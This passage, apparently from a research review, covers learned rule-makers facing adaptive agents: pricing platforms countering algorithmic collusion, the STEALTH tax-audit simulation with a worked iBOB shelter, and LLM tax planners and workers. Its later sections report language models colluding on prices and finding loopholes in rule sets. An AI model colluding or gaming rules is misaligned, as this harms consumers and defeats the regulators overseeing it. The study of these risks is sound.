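The planner's score is the number of times the agent picks the right option, minus a penalty for intervening. The agents here explore mostly at the start, but the planner trained on agents that explored little.

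| Planner | New agents that explore little | New agents that explore a lot |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 3 | 12 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 119 | 77 |
| Prediction only | 123 | 75 |
| Meta-learning only | 133 | 77 |
| MERMAIDE, no practice | 148 | 89 |
| MERMAIDE, one practice episode | 154 | 87 |

MERMAIDE came first in both columns, even without practice, but its score fell by about 40 per cent when the agents explored more than those it had trained on. Prediction mattered more with agents that made random choices throughout the episode. The planners without a prediction network stopped intervening when the training agents made half their choices at random, because they kept paying for incentives that seemed to achieve nothing. The AI Economist's untrained agents can stop working for a similar reason.

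The planner had even more trouble when the agent's learning algorithm changed. Banerjee and colleagues trained a planner on more predictable agents and tested it on more random ones, and found that it kept its advantage over the prediction-only planner only when the random agents explored little. Training on the more random agents and testing on the predictable ones worked better. A designer who is unsure how people learn might therefore do well to train the planner on agents that behave more randomly than people probably do.

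Knowing how an agent learns also helps a planner time its interventions. Banerjee and colleagues compared two fixed plans with the same total cost, one intervening in each of the first 20 steps and the other every tenth step. The first plan scored higher with agents that explore early, because it reached them before they settled on a favourite. A tax planner might get more from an incentive offered while people are still choosing an occupation than from the same incentive offered later.

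These tests differ greatly from a tax system. They use one agent, whose situation never changes and who starts afresh after each practice episode, which real taxpayers can't do. Meta-learning guarantees adaptation only to agents drawn from the same range as those in the training set. The agent also learns from its rewards without considering how its choices will affect the planner, so it would never hold back income to keep next year's taxes low. Banerjee and colleagues leave the study of agents that adapt against the planner to future work.

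## What happens when the learned rule governs a marketplace or tax audits?

Agents can also learn to work against rule-makers in settings other than income tax. Sellers on an online marketplace can learn to keep prices high, and promoters of tax shelters can search for transactions that auditors overlook. Researchers have simulated both cases with a rule-maker that also adapts. In the marketplace, the rule-maker brought prices down to the lowest level at which sellers still made a profit. In the audit simulation, the outcome depended on whether auditors could watch for every scheme at once.

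### How sellers learn to keep prices high

Brero, Lepore and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Mitigate AI Collusion on Economic Platforms*, simulated a marketplace with two sellers, who each pay 1 to supply a unit of their product. Each round, the sellers each pick one of five evenly spaced prices from 0.95 to 2.10. Buyers prefer lower prices, but some like one product better than the other, so a seller that charges more than its rival still keeps some customers.

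The sellers use Q-learning, a simple kind of reinforcement learning that fills in a table instead of training a neural network. The table has a row for each of the 25 pairs of prices that the sellers could have charged in the last round, and a column for each price the seller could charge now. Each entry estimates the long-run profit from charging that price after that pair. When a seller charges price $a$ after pair $s$, it updates the entry:

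$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow 0.85\,Q(s,a) + 0.15\left[\text{profit} + 0.95\,\max_{a'} Q(s',a')\right]$$

Here $s'$ is the new pair of prices. The seller either charges the price with the highest entry or explores by charging a random one, and it explores less often over time.

The paper's demand formula gives the following profits per round for one seller at two of the five prices.

| | Rival charges 1.53 | Rival charges 1.81 |
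|---|---|---|
| Seller charges 1.53 | 0.24 | 0.36 |
| Seller charges 1.81 | 0.18 | 0.33 |

In a single round, a seller earns more at 1.53 whether its rival charges 1.53 or 1.81, so competition should bring both down to 1.53. But the rounds repeat, and each seller's table accounts for the rival's last price. If a seller cuts its price from 1.81 to 1.53 and the rival responds by matching it, the seller gains 0.03 once and then loses 0.08 in every round that both stay at 1.53, which it can learn from its profits alone.

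Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, found that Q-learning sellers consistently reached prices above the competitive level without communicating. They punished price cuts with a period of low prices, then gradually raised prices again.

High prices don't always depend on punishment. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) reviews work in which sellers ended up at high prices because they explored too little. It also covers evidence that margins in local German petrol duopolies rose when both stations adopted pricing software, but not when only one did. Brero and colleagues point out that this kind of coordination probably doesn't break antitrust law, because the sellers never make an agreement. That is one reason to look for a remedy in the marketplace's own rules.

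### Hiding the expensive sellers

The platform in these simulations can't set prices, but it decides which sellers buyers see, much as Amazon does with its "buy box". Johnson, Rhodes and Wildenbeest (2023), in *Platform Design When Sellers Use Pricing Algorithms*, studied hand-written rules for making that choice. The simplest shows buyers only the cheaper seller, which makes undercutting more tempting. If both sellers charge 1.81, the platform shows each half the time, and each earns 0.28 on average. A seller that cuts its price to 1.53 earns 0.46 instead. However, sellers can still share the market by taking turns. Johnson and colleagues found that preventing this may require a rule that also depends on past prices.

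Brero and colleagues' platform learns a price threshold and hides any seller that charges more. It can set a different threshold for each pair of current prices, and it can show both sellers. Its reward is consumer surplus, the value that buyers get beyond what they pay:

$$\text{surplus} = 0.25\,\log\Big(1 + \sum_{i \text{ shown}} e^{(2-p_i)/0.25}\Big)$$

where $p_i$ is seller $i$'s price. With the sellers' five prices, this gives:

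| Sellers that buyers see | Consumer surplus |
|---|---|
| Both, at 1.81 | 0.41 |
| Both, at 1.53 | 0.67 |
| One, at 1.24 | 0.77 |
| Both, at 1.24 | 0.94 |

The learned rules achieved an average surplus of about 0.94 over ten runs and clearly beat both hand-written rules. Part of the advantage comes from showing both sellers. A rule that shows only one can't achieve a surplus above 0.77 unless that seller charges less than its costs.

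The learned rule works much like a price cap. With a threshold just above 1.24, a seller that charges 1.24 makes a profit (0.12 if its rival charges the same), while a seller that charges more earns nothing, whatever its rival does. Punishing a price cut is pointless because the sellers have no profitable higher price to return to.

### Scoring the platform after the sellers adapt

Brero and colleagues trained the platform with a leader-and-follower method related to Gerstgrasser and Parkes's. At the start of each episode, the sellers reset their exploration and then learn for 50,000 rounds while the platform earns no reward. The sellers' tables then freeze, and the platform collects its reward over 30 rounds. Its network updates only after those 30 rounds. Training lasts 50 million rounds, or about 1,000 episodes.

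For comparison, they trained versions in which the platform and the sellers learned at the same time and the platform earned a reward in every round. These versions did no better than the stronger hand-written rule. Zheng and colleagues published no such comparison for the AI Economist, so this result is some of the best evidence that a rule-maker should be scored on what happens after agents adapt.

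Randomness in the rule hindered learning, whereas random tax rates in the AI Economist helped agents learn. In the main experiments, the platform picked a threshold the first time it saw a pair of prices and kept it for the rest of the episode. When it picked a new threshold every time it saw the pair, training barely improved the rule. Unlike the tax agents, the sellers can't see the current rule, so a changing threshold only makes their profits harder to predict.

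The comparison with the hand-written rules isn't quite even, because sellers under the learned rule had less time to learn to collude. Brero and colleagues tested the hand-written rules on sellers that had finished learning. Under the learned rule, sellers would still choose a random price about 61 per cent of the time after 50,000 rounds, so they turned exploration off for the scoring rounds. The shorter learning time shouldn't matter for a fixed threshold, since no amount of learning makes a hidden seller profitable. It could matter for a threshold that varies with prices, and a longer test would settle whether it does.

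The training worked just as well when the platform, like a real one, couldn't see the sellers' tables. It also worked when sellers restarted their exploration at random times, as long as they stopped exploring while the platform was being scored.

### When costs or goals change

A fixed threshold works only if the platform has the sellers' costs right. If the cost of a unit rises from 1 to 1.38, a seller that charges 1.24 loses money, and the platform hides any seller that charges enough to cover its costs. Consumer surplus then falls to zero. To make the rule more robust, Brero and colleagues had sellers quote random prices in 40 per cent of the scoring rounds. After this training, the variable threshold allowed sellers with higher costs to be shown and still reduced collusion considerably at the original costs.

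Low-cost sellers might exploit this flexibility. The platform can't observe costs, just as the tax planner can't observe skill, so two low-cost sellers could quote the prices that high-cost sellers would need. This risk grows as the platform becomes more willing to accept high prices from sellers that need them.

Whether coordination harms buyers also depends on what sellers can control. In *Algorithmic Collusion of Pricing and Advertising on E-commerce Platforms* (2025), sellers choose their prices and their bids for advertising. When searching takes buyers a lot of time or effort, the sellers can learn to bid less for advertising, which lowers their costs and can bring prices below the competitive level. In that case, a platform that treated all coordination as harmful would make buyers worse off.

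A platform's interests may also differ from those of buyers. Brero and colleagues reward their platform for consumer surplus, but a real platform also cares about its own revenue. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes a study by Affonso in which a platform and its sellers separately learned strategies that exploited the biases of AI shopping assistants and harmed consumers.

Other attempts to use a learning regulator have been less successful. According to Brero and colleagues, Abada and Lambin tried one in a simulated electricity market, and welfare ended up lower than under collusion.

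### The same market with language-model sellers

Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, used the same costs and demand but had a language model, DeepSeek-V3.1, set each seller's price. The sellers could charge any price up to a ceiling. The competitive price was about 1.47, and a monopolist owning both sellers would have charged about 1.93.

Garra tested three remedies. The first warned sellers in their instructions that someone was monitoring the market. The second deducted from profits a penalty equal to a detection probability multiplied by the seller's accumulated overcharging. The last added a third seller that chose prices at random around the competitive level. The table covers sellers instructed to avoid anything that would undermine profitability. The collusion index is 0 at the competitive price and 1 at the monopoly price.

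| Remedy | Average price | Collusion index | Runs above the competitive price |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.73 | 0.57 | 7 of 7 |
| Warning | 1.58 | 0.24 | 6 of 7 |
| Penalty | 1.51 | 0.08 | 3 of 7 |
| Random third seller | 1.33 | −0.37 | 0 of 7 |

The penalty worked although the sellers didn't know about it and saw only their reduced profits. The third seller had the largest effect, but it also took customers from the other two, so its effect combines ordinary competition with any disruption of collusion. The competitive price in that row is about 1.38. Sellers whose instructions mentioned that lower prices sell more already charged less than the competitive price on average without any remedy. The ranking is tentative because there were only seven runs for each set of instructions.

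Garra's regulator doesn't learn, so this experiment tests what kind of rule works, not whether a planner could find it. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) suggests that mixing different kinds of sellers may prevent collusion without a regulator during trading. Pairs of similar language-model sellers colluded readily, but a language model paired with a Q-learning seller did not, because the Q-learning seller didn't respond to the language model's attempts to coordinate.

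### A tax shelter made of ordinary transactions

Tax auditors face agents with many more options than five prices. In the United States, auditors learned to detect a tax shelter called BOSS, but their changes didn't catch a variant that promoters then sold as "Son of BOSS". Hemberg, Rosen and colleagues (2016), in *Detecting tax evasion*, built a simulation called STEALTH to anticipate such moves. It uses evolutionary search instead of reinforcement learning. The program keeps a population of schemes and a population of audits, copies the ones that score well and randomly changes the copies. Individual schemes and audits don't learn from experience.

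Their main example, iBOB, depends on an asset's basis, which is roughly what the owner paid for it. The owner owes tax on the sale price minus the basis, so raising the basis on paper lowers the tax. A partnership pays no income tax itself but passes its gains on to its partners.

Suppose Mr Jones controls a partnership that owns a hotel. His share of the hotel is worth 198 and has a basis of 119, so a sale would give him a taxable gain of 79. Before the sale, a family trust he also controls buys the share with a promissory note for 198, which it never intends to pay. A provision of partnership tax law lets the trust raise the basis to 198, so the taxable gain is zero when the partnership sells the hotel. The seller of the share would owe tax on the note only when the trust paid it.

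Each transaction looks lawful on its own, but Hemberg and colleagues call the whole sequence evasion because its only purpose is to avoid tax. Courts can disallow it on that ground.

### How the program represents schemes and audits

STEALTH stores each scheme as a list of whole numbers, which a set of grammar rules turns into transactions. To choose one of the five people and partnerships, the program divides the next number by five and takes the remainder. The number 11 leaves 1, which selects NewCo, the partnership that owns the hotel, while 10 leaves 0, which selects Mr Brown, the eventual buyer. Further numbers determine what the two exchange. A random change to one number can therefore produce a different buyer or replace cash with a promissory note. The program rejects impossible transactions, such as selling something the seller doesn't own.

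An audit is a list of points for suspicious events. In the experiments, these events included exchanging the hotel for an annuity (a promise of later payments) and trading with a partnership that one partly owns. The points must add up to 1, to represent limited resources, so an auditor can watch one event more closely only by watching the others less. The audit score is

$$s = \sum_i \alpha_i f_i$$

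where $\alpha_i$ is the number of points for event $i$ and $f_i$ is how often it occurs in the scheme. Hemberg and colleagues treat the score as the likelihood of an audit. If a scheme creates a deductible loss of $d$, its fitness is $d(1-s)$, and the audit's fitness is $-d(1-s)$. A scheme with a deductible loss of 80 and an audit score of 0.25 is therefore worth 60 to the evader and −60 to the auditor.

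In STEALTH, the two fitness functions are exact opposites, so any reduction in evasion counts as a gain for the auditor, and it never has a reason to tolerate a scheme. The AI Economist's planner could accept tax gaming if it raised welfare. Real auditors may have other motives. In *Supervised tax compliance and evasion from a spatial evolutionary game perspective* (2026), regulators copy others who are doing better, so some start to take bribes from evaders.

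### When the runs settle and when they cycle

Hemberg and colleagues ran three main experiments, each with 100 runs of 100 generations. Both populations had 100 members, and the program scored each member against half of the other population.

In the first experiment, no audit point could detect iBOB. Evaders usually began with more visible schemes, and the audit points shifted towards those schemes. If random changes then produced iBOB, it spread through the population, and the audit points stopped changing because no combination could catch it. This happened in 34 per cent of runs. In the others, the evaders either got stuck on a scheme the audits had caught or moved back and forth between visible schemes. Hemberg and colleagues expect these runs to reach iBOB eventually, but they didn't run them long enough to check.

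The second experiment added an audit point for iBOB. The schemes' fitness stayed at its minimum, and the audit points averaged about a quarter for each of the four suspicious events.

For the third, Hemberg and colleagues required every audit to give one event zero points, so every audit would miss some scheme. The two populations now kept cycling. Evaders moved to a scheme that most audits missed, the audits gradually shifted their points to catch it, and another scheme then spread among the evaders.

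A simplified version shows why this requirement matters. Suppose there are four equally valuable schemes, and each triggers a different audit point once.

| Audit points | Evader's best scheme | Share of the benefit it keeps |
|---|---|---|
| A quarter on each scheme | Any | 75% |
| A third on each of three schemes | The fourth | 100% |
| A third on each of three, with the omitted scheme chosen at random | Any | 75% on average |

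If the auditor puts a quarter of its points on each scheme, an evader gains nothing by switching schemes, and the auditor can't do better by moving points. If one scheme must get zero points, the auditor always leaves a scheme open to evaders. But evaders can't exploit this if the auditor picks that scheme at random and keeps the choice secret. They still need a way to find out which scheme auditors are currently ignoring. In STEALTH, selection meets that need, because the schemes that most audits miss produce the most copies.

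Hemberg and colleagues designed the third experiment to produce cycles, so the cycles don't show that real tax audits behave this way. They also didn't compare any of the schemes with real tax returns. Their results show how much depends on what auditors can observe. In the first experiment, auditors could change the weight on existing criteria but couldn't invent the one they needed.

Adding criteria creates its own difficulty. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (2026) finds that the best audits become harder to compute as people's methods of gaming grow more varied, but not as the population grows. This result assumes the auditor already knows what people gain from gaming. An auditor that must learn this through its own inspections also incurs losses while it learns. If everyone stops using a method at the same audit rate, the auditor's total loss from not knowing that rate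 grows logarithmically with the number of rounds $T$. If different groups stop at different rates, the loss can grow as fast as $T^{2/3}$. These results assume that the mix of people stays the same, so an auditor facing newly invented schemes would have a harder task.

### Searching real tax law for loopholes

Fratrič, Holzenberger and Restrepo Amariles (2025), in *Can AI expose tax loopholes?*, criticise simulations such as the AI Economist for leaving out clever forms of non-compliance. They translated parts of American, Irish, Dutch and European law into logical rules, then searched for ways an American company could set up subsidiaries and license a patent to them. They compared plans that earned the same sales revenue in the same four countries, so large differences in after-tax profit pointed to possible loopholes.

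The search found the "Double Irish with a Dutch Sandwich", a scheme that multinational companies used to avoid billions of dollars in tax. An Irish company managed from Bermuda licenses a patent to a Dutch company, which licenses it to the rest of the group. A second program then learned a rule for recognising the most profitable plans. The rule caught about 67 per cent of them and wrongly flagged 0.6 per cent of the others. The paper labels these two rates the other way round, but its other figures fit only this reading. The overall accuracy was 98 per cent, but these figures imply that only about 4 per cent of plans were avoidance schemes, so calling every plan innocent would have been right about 96 per cent of the time.

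Fratrič and colleagues didn't repeat the search with the new rule in force, so they can't say which scheme companies would try next. The third that the rule missed would be an obvious place to start. Language models may also widen the search. In *Can LLMs Identify Tax Abuse?*, Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme (2025) report that a language model found an apparently new way to reduce US taxes.

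### Who set the pace?

The AI Economist, Brero and colleagues' marketplace and STEALTH gave the two sides different options and different amounts of time to adapt.

| | AI Economist | Marketplace | STEALTH |
|---|---|---|---|
| What agents could do | Work, trade and time their income | Choose one of five prices | Combine transactions into schemes |
| What the rule-maker could change | Seven tax rates | The price above which it hides a seller | The points for a fixed list of events |
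| Timing of updates | Ten agent updates for each planner update | 50,000 rounds of seller learning before each platform update | One generation at a time for both |

In the marketplace, the platform acted as the leader because it waited for sellers to adapt before judging its rule. Its price threshold was also an unusually strong tool. Sellers could respond only by choosing another price, and a low enough threshold made every price above it worthless to them. A tax planner has no equivalent tool because its agents can respond in many more ways.

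In STEALTH's third experiment, evaders moved first and audits followed, although both populations changed once per generation. This is probably because a new scheme is profitable as soon as most audits miss it, while an audit that catches the scheme scores little until the scheme is common. The audits were also scored only against schemes already in circulation, so they earned nothing for anticipating new ones. Brero and colleagues' method would instead hold an audit fixed, let evaders search for the best response and score the audit against the response they found. Any single audit would still fail this test because one event always carries zero points, but the score could favour auditors that randomly varied which event that was.

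## What changes when planner and workers are language models?

Most of the planners and agents described so far learn by adjusting the numbers, or weights, inside a neural network. Since 2024, researchers have also built planners and workers from large language models, which are trained on huge amounts of text to predict what comes next. The model's weights stay fixed during the simulation. It adapts only because its prompt, or input text, includes a record of its past actions and their results. Researchers call this in-context learning.

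In the flat-tax example, the worker faces a rate of 40 per cent. If its prompt reports that 0.8 units of labour brought a utility of 0.16 and 0.5 units brought 0.175, a language model might guess that the best amount is closer to 0.5 and try 0.6, which is the best response. A network that learns by weight updates would need many more trials. But the language model's weights don't change, so the worker loses what it has learned if someone deletes the record from its prompt.

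A language model has also been trained on a great deal of text about taxes and how people react to them. It can therefore react to a tax rise it has never experienced, but it may do what people in that text would do rather than what the simulation rewards. The AI Economist's agents had no such text to imitate, so whatever they learned about taxes came from their rewards. With language-model workers, it is much harder to tell whether they are adapting to the tax or imitating their training text.

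### Workers with personas

*LLM Economist* (Karten, Li and colleagues, 2025) simulates 100 workers and a planner, all running on a small, 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model. Each worker has a fixed skill level, drawn from a distribution that matches American survey data on incomes. At each step, the worker chooses to work between 0 and 100 hours a week and earns its skill level times its hours. The planner taxes that income in brackets and shares the revenue equally.

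Each worker also has a persona. One is a 32-year-old entrepreneur who works more than 60 hours a week and feels that higher taxes punish success. Another is a teacher who regards taxes as a civic duty. In the version that uses these opinions, a worker's utility is

$$u = \frac{\hat z^{\,1-\eta}-1}{1-\eta} - \psi\, l^{\delta} - (1-s)\,\phi$$

where $\hat z$ is income after tax and transfers, $l$ is hours worked, and $\eta$, $\psi$ and $\delta$ are constants. The new part is the last term. The language model judges, in character, whether the worker is satisfied with its taxes, and $s$ is 1 if it is and 0 if it isn't. A dissatisfied worker loses $\phi$, which is large enough that one unsuitable bracket halves its utility. A second version leaves this term out.

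The planner maximises the sum of the workers' utilities, each divided by that worker's income before tax. At the start of each tax year, it reads a summary of incomes and utilities, recent welfare scores and the best tax rates so far. It can then move each rate by up to 20 percentage points. Its prompt encourages it to try varied rates at first and later settle on those that worked. Removing the encouragement to explore lowered welfare from 84.9 to 77.9 per cent of the estimated optimum, and removing the instruction to settle lowered it to 63.0 per cent.

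The workers get more help than that. In one example, the prompt states that reducing a worker's labour reduced its utility, so 10 hours is too low and it needs to work more. The program supplies this conclusion, and the model only has to choose a larger number. Some of the apparent learning is therefore an ordinary search rule written in English.

### How long the planner waits

A tax year lasts 128 steps, during which the rates stay fixed and the workers adjust. Karten and colleagues chose this length after comparing several options. The number of schedules in the table follows from the other two columns.

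| Steps in a tax year | Total steps | Schedules tried | Welfare, share of estimated optimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 310 | 39 | 62.3% |
| 16 | 600 | 38 | 64.9% |
| 64 | 2,000 | 31 | 84.9% |
| 128 | 6,000 | 47 | 90.0% |
| 256 | 6,000 | 23 | 90.0% |

The run with the longest years tied for first despite trying the fewest schedules. Runs with longer years also had more steps, which could have made the comparison unfair, but the planner learns from schedules rather than steps. The result is therefore fairly good evidence that the planner has to wait for workers to adapt, as the marketplace platform did. The workers' utilities stopped changing about 120 steps after a new schedule. The "optimum" must be an estimate, since an exact solution is infeasible in this setting, according to the paper's appendix.

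The standard run has 3,000 steps, or about 23 tax years, but Karten and colleagues also tracked incomes over 6,000 steps. The share of workers in each bracket before tax stayed stable, while taxes moved about 15 per cent of workers into lower brackets after tax. They interpret the stable incomes as a sign that the workers were optimising well. The workers could equally have barely reacted to the tax, since staying close to the default of 40 hours would produce the same result.

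### What the gains of 93 and 114 per cent measure

The paper's largest welfare gains come from the version with seven tax brackets and opinionated workers. Compared with the statutory US federal rates, the language-model planner's schedule raised welfare among the same simulated workers by 93 per cent, and a schedule labelled "Saez" raised it by 114 per cent.

Karten and colleagues produced the second schedule by varying the rates in the planner's finished schedule over a grid and keeping the best result. They didn't use the Saez formula because they couldn't estimate a single elasticity for the seven brackets. A search that starts from the planner's schedule and keeps improvements should end up at least as good. The 114 per cent therefore shows that the planner had missed a better schedule nearby, but it is weak evidence of how the formula would perform by itself.

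The dissatisfaction penalty probably accounts for much of both gains. Suppose a worker's utility is 100 when it is satisfied and 50 when it isn't. If a new schedule leaves its hours and income unchanged, but the model rates the schedule as acceptable to someone with that persona, the worker's utility rises by 100 per cent. In principle, nearly all of the 93 per cent gain could come from changes of opinion. One worker that Karten and colleagues followed began about 30,000 units below its penalty-free utility and had made up almost all of the shortfall by the last tax year. They don't report how much of the total gain came from satisfaction and how much from income or leisure.

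The other comparison has three brackets and no penalty. Here they did estimate elasticities and apply the formula, again starting from the planner's solution. The formula's rates were higher than the planner's in every bracket and achieved higher welfare. The 93 and 114 per cent figures don't apply to this case.

According to the abstract, the planner improves welfare relative to Saez solutions, but it did worse in both of these comparisons. The body of the paper makes a weaker claim, that the planner comes within 10 to 35 per cent of the Saez result. A stronger model might close part of the gap, since GPT-4o reached 98 per cent of the estimated optimum in a separate test where Llama reached 90 per cent.

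### Could these workers game the tax?

Karten and colleagues report no tax gaming, and their workers could hardly have gamed the tax by timing their income. Each step's income is taxed separately, so bunching income into fewer steps could save tax where rates fall as income rises. But a worker's utility also depends on each step's income separately, and extra income is worth less the more it has, so uneven income lowers its total utility. The AI Economist's agents didn't have this problem because they could save their coins. The prompts also push each worker towards a single best number of hours.

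Letting workers elect the planner led to something closer to exploitation. In an economy of three, two workers kept voting each other into office and held their utilities at around 8,000, while the third worker's was about 25 per cent lower. The pair did this by taking control of the tax rules, not by finding a gap in them. With 100 workers, the office changed hands almost every year, and welfare jumped or drifted depending on who won.

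The two workers may have learned this from their rewards, but majorities that exploit minorities are also a stock theme of political writing, and the model was trained on plenty of it. One could rerun the game with a neutrally worded prompt that doesn't mention taxes, votes or government. If the coalition still formed, imitation would be a less likely explanation.

### A language-model planner with agents that train

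The earlier *Large Legislative Models* (Gasztowtt, Smith and colleagues, 2024) replaced only the planner with a language model, using GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash to set rules for agents that learn by ordinary reinforcement learning. The planner's prompt describes the problem and lists the rules tried so far with their results. After each new rule, the agents train until they have roughly adapted, and the planner then gets its score.

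The tests used three games. In Harvest, seven agents pick apples, which grow back only if the agents leave enough on nearby trees. The planner sets three tax rates, and the rate an agent pays depends on how many apples it has picked in the last ten steps. The other two games are versions of the Cleanup and Escape Room games used to test MetaGrad, the planner that differentiates through the agents' learning. The table gives the number of steps each planner needed before it settled, followed by its final score.

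| Planner | Harvest | Clean Up | Escape Room |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 36,000 (46.4) | 90,000 (35.6) | 32 (25.3) |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 51,000 (44.4) | 89,000 (39.2) | 34 (24.4) |
| AI Economist's method | 984,000 (44.7) | 2,465,000 (43.9) | 5,050 (23.5) |
| Simple trial and error | 587,000 (44.0) | 2,003,000 (38.2) | 4,840 (24.0) |

The last row shows epsilon-greedy, which usually repeats the best rule so far and occasionally tries a random one. It needed fewer steps than the AI Economist's method in all three games, though it scored clearly lower in Clean Up. MetaGrad failed to settle in any of the games, but Gasztowtt and colleagues say they may not have found the right settings for it.

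These counts include only the steps used for scoring, not the agents' training after each new rule. Including that training makes the difference larger in Harvest, where an episode has 1,000 steps. GPT-4o mini needed three scoring episodes for each set of tax rates, so it tried about 12 sets. The AI Economist's method needed one per set and tried about 984. With five training episodes for each set, the totals are roughly 96,000 steps for GPT-4o mini and 5.9 million for the AI Economist's method. Neither total includes the agents' initial training or the enormous amount of computation used to train the language model.

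The language models needed only 12 attempts because they could draw on prior knowledge of the problem. When Gasztowtt and colleagues removed the problem description and asked for numbers that would maximise an unnamed function, both models did worse in all three games. Prior knowledge can also hurt performance. In Clean Up, the language models tended to avoid extreme incentives. Gemini typically offered agents about 2 for cleaning, while the AI Economist's method settled on about 2.75 and scored higher.

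The agents in Harvest could lower their tax by timing their picking. If the rate rises with the number of apples an agent has recently picked, the agent can lower its tax by spacing out its picking, which also lets the apples grow back, as the planner wants. A rate that fell with that number would instead reward fast picking and damage the orchard. These agents update their weights, so they could discover such a strategy from reward alone. However, they return to their starting weights after each tax schedule and then train for only five episodes, so they can't carry a strategy over to the next one. Gasztowtt and colleagues report no loopholes.

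They also replaced everything the AI Economist's planner observes in Gather-Trade-Build with a constant, and performance didn't change over three runs. The planner apparently did just as well without reacting to the agents' incomes, which makes a ratchet effect less likely. The evidence is indirect, since they didn't compare what the builders earned.

In *Economic World Model* (2026), a language model planner proposes several policies and simulates the consequences of each before choosing one to impose. Over five pairs of runs, it achieved higher reward than the same kind of planner without the simulator, for both taxes and pensions. Simulation lets the planner anticipate the workers' response without calculating how they learn, but this depends on the simulator predicting that response correctly.

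### TaxAgent's claim to beat the Saez rates

*TaxAgent* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2025) uses language models for both the planner and the workers, simulating 50 households over 120 months. Each month, a household reads about its job, expected wage, savings, prices and tax rates. It answers with two numbers between 0 and 1, its willingness to work and the share of its money it will spend. Every three months, it reviews its past decisions. The planner sees everyone's income and wealth, along with recent figures for equality and productivity, and is told to choose the seven tax rates it considers best for society.

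Wang and colleagues scored the planner's results by multiplying equality by productivity, and compared them with results under the federal schedule, the Saez formula and no tax. For the first 40 months, the planner did about as well as the federal schedule and the Saez formula. It pulled ahead later and led clearly after month 80. Versions with two other language models as planner gave broadly similar results, although the one using GPT-4o declined after month 100. The paper plots the advantage as curves but doesn't give a percentage.

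There is some doubt about whether the planner really beat the Saez formula. The general formula printed in the paper's appendix is

$$T'(z) = \frac{1-G(z)+e\,z\,g(z)}{1+e\,g(z)}$$

where $G(z)$ is the share of households that earn less than $z$, $g(z)$ is the density of incomes there and $e$ is the elasticity. In the usual formula, $G(z)$ is a welfare weight, and a higher elasticity lowers the rate. Here it normally raises it. Suppose half the households earn less than 10,000 dollars and the density at that income is 0.00003 per dollar. The printed formula gives a rate of 50 per cent if people don't respond to tax at all, and 80 per cent if the elasticity is 1.

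If the simulation used the formula as printed, the planner beat a different tax system labeled as Saez's. The misprint may be only in the appendix. Wang and colleagues attribute the Saez system's weak long-run performance to its higher rates for low earners, but those rates don't show which formula the simulation used, because the correct formula also produced rates that fell as income rose in Gather-Trade-Build.

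Oddly, TaxAgent's untaxed economy was the least productive, with unemployment above 10 per cent, compared with 2 to 5 per cent under the taxes. In the AI Economist, the untaxed economy was the most productive. TaxAgent measures productivity by average wealth, and its wages and prices depend on demand, so redistribution might help by changing how much households spend. The households may instead be reproducing what the language model learned from text about unregulated markets. Changing only the tax rate in a household's prompt would show whether it works less when it keeps less of its income.

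Households in TaxAgent have little room for tax gaming. A household that works in a given month supplies a full month's labour, so it can't earn two months' income in one. But it sees the new rates before deciding whether to work, so it could take time off when they are high. Wang and colleagues don't report any such behaviour.

The planner also shows signs of imitation. In the sample prompt, it had replaced the US federal rates of 10, 12, 22, 24, 32, 35 and 37 per cent with 10, 15, 25, 30, 35, 40 and 45. The new rates are a steeper, rounded version of the federal schedule, which a person asked for a fairer tax might well write without looking at the data.

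### Do language models exploit rules that a planner has learned?

There doesn't yet seem to be a published experiment in which language-model agents find loopholes in rules that a learning planner sets to raise welfare. Two studies from 2026 each cover part of this question.

In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) had language models write plans for getting the best outcome under 72 simulated sets of rules. The prompts didn't ask for loopholes. Whenever a plan exploited one, the program patched the rules and the model tried again. Thirty-two of the rule sets came from real regulations whose loopholes the authorities later closed. The other 40 had planted loopholes, and half of these rule sets were for invented institutions and half for fictional worlds.

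This allows a direct comparison between weight updates and fixed weights. The figures are the share of known loopholes that each method found.

| Method | Real regulations | Invented institutions | Fictional worlds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight updates | 61% | 52% | 52% |
| Fixed weights, many attempts at once | 54% | 44% | 61% |
| Fixed weights, repeated prompting with patches | 43% | 46% | 51% |
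| Fixed weights, evolving prompts | 53% | 52% | 59% |

Updating the weights helped with the real regulations but gave no clear advantage elsewhere. The model may have read about the real loopholes during its original training. This can't fully explain the difference, because the models with fixed weights had read the same text, but the updates may have made the model better at using what it already knew. They may also have taught it a more general skill, since a model trained only on the real regulations, at its best checkpoint, beat models trained directly on the planted sets by more than 15 percentage points.

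The fixed-weight rows matter most for the tax simulations because they show that language models can find loopholes without weight updates when they are free to write a plan. The workers in the LLM Economist can answer only with a number of hours, and TaxAgent's households only with two fractions. Their failure to game the tax therefore reflects these restricted answers more than the abilities of language models. *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (2026) similarly criticizes economic simulations with language models in general, many of which have only two agents and a fixed way of interacting.

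Liu and colleagues' study has no planner. Its patches respond to the last loophole without weighing the drawbacks of closing it, so the program has no way to keep a loophole that is worth keeping. *When Firms Learn to Game the Rules* (He, 2026) includes a regulator that learns, but both the regulator and the firms use tabular Q-learning rather than language models. Compared with fixed, machine-readable rules, the learning regulator reduced an index of consumer harm from 0.202 to 0.183, but the share of firms using strategies close to the legal limit fell only from 87 to 81 per cent. The learning regulator also changed its rules far more than one that tightened them when harm rose, scoring 3.1 on He's measure of rule changes against 0.24.

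If both planner and workers were language models, the planner would face a difficulty that earlier planners didn't. *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (2026) points out that a language model reacts to the wording of its prompt and isn't the rational player that the theory assumes, so a rule designed for such a player may not change its behavior. The planner could then raise welfare by finding a phrase that makes workers compliant, without changing the tax rates. Real taxpayers might not react to that phrase.

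Language models can also react to a rule before they experience its effects. In *Institutional AI*, a firm under penalty could read in its prompt that it needed two more clean rounds for relief. A language model could plan around that condition on first reading, whereas a Q-learning firm would have to discover it through repeated penalties. The planner may therefore have less time before agents exploit a weakness in its rule.

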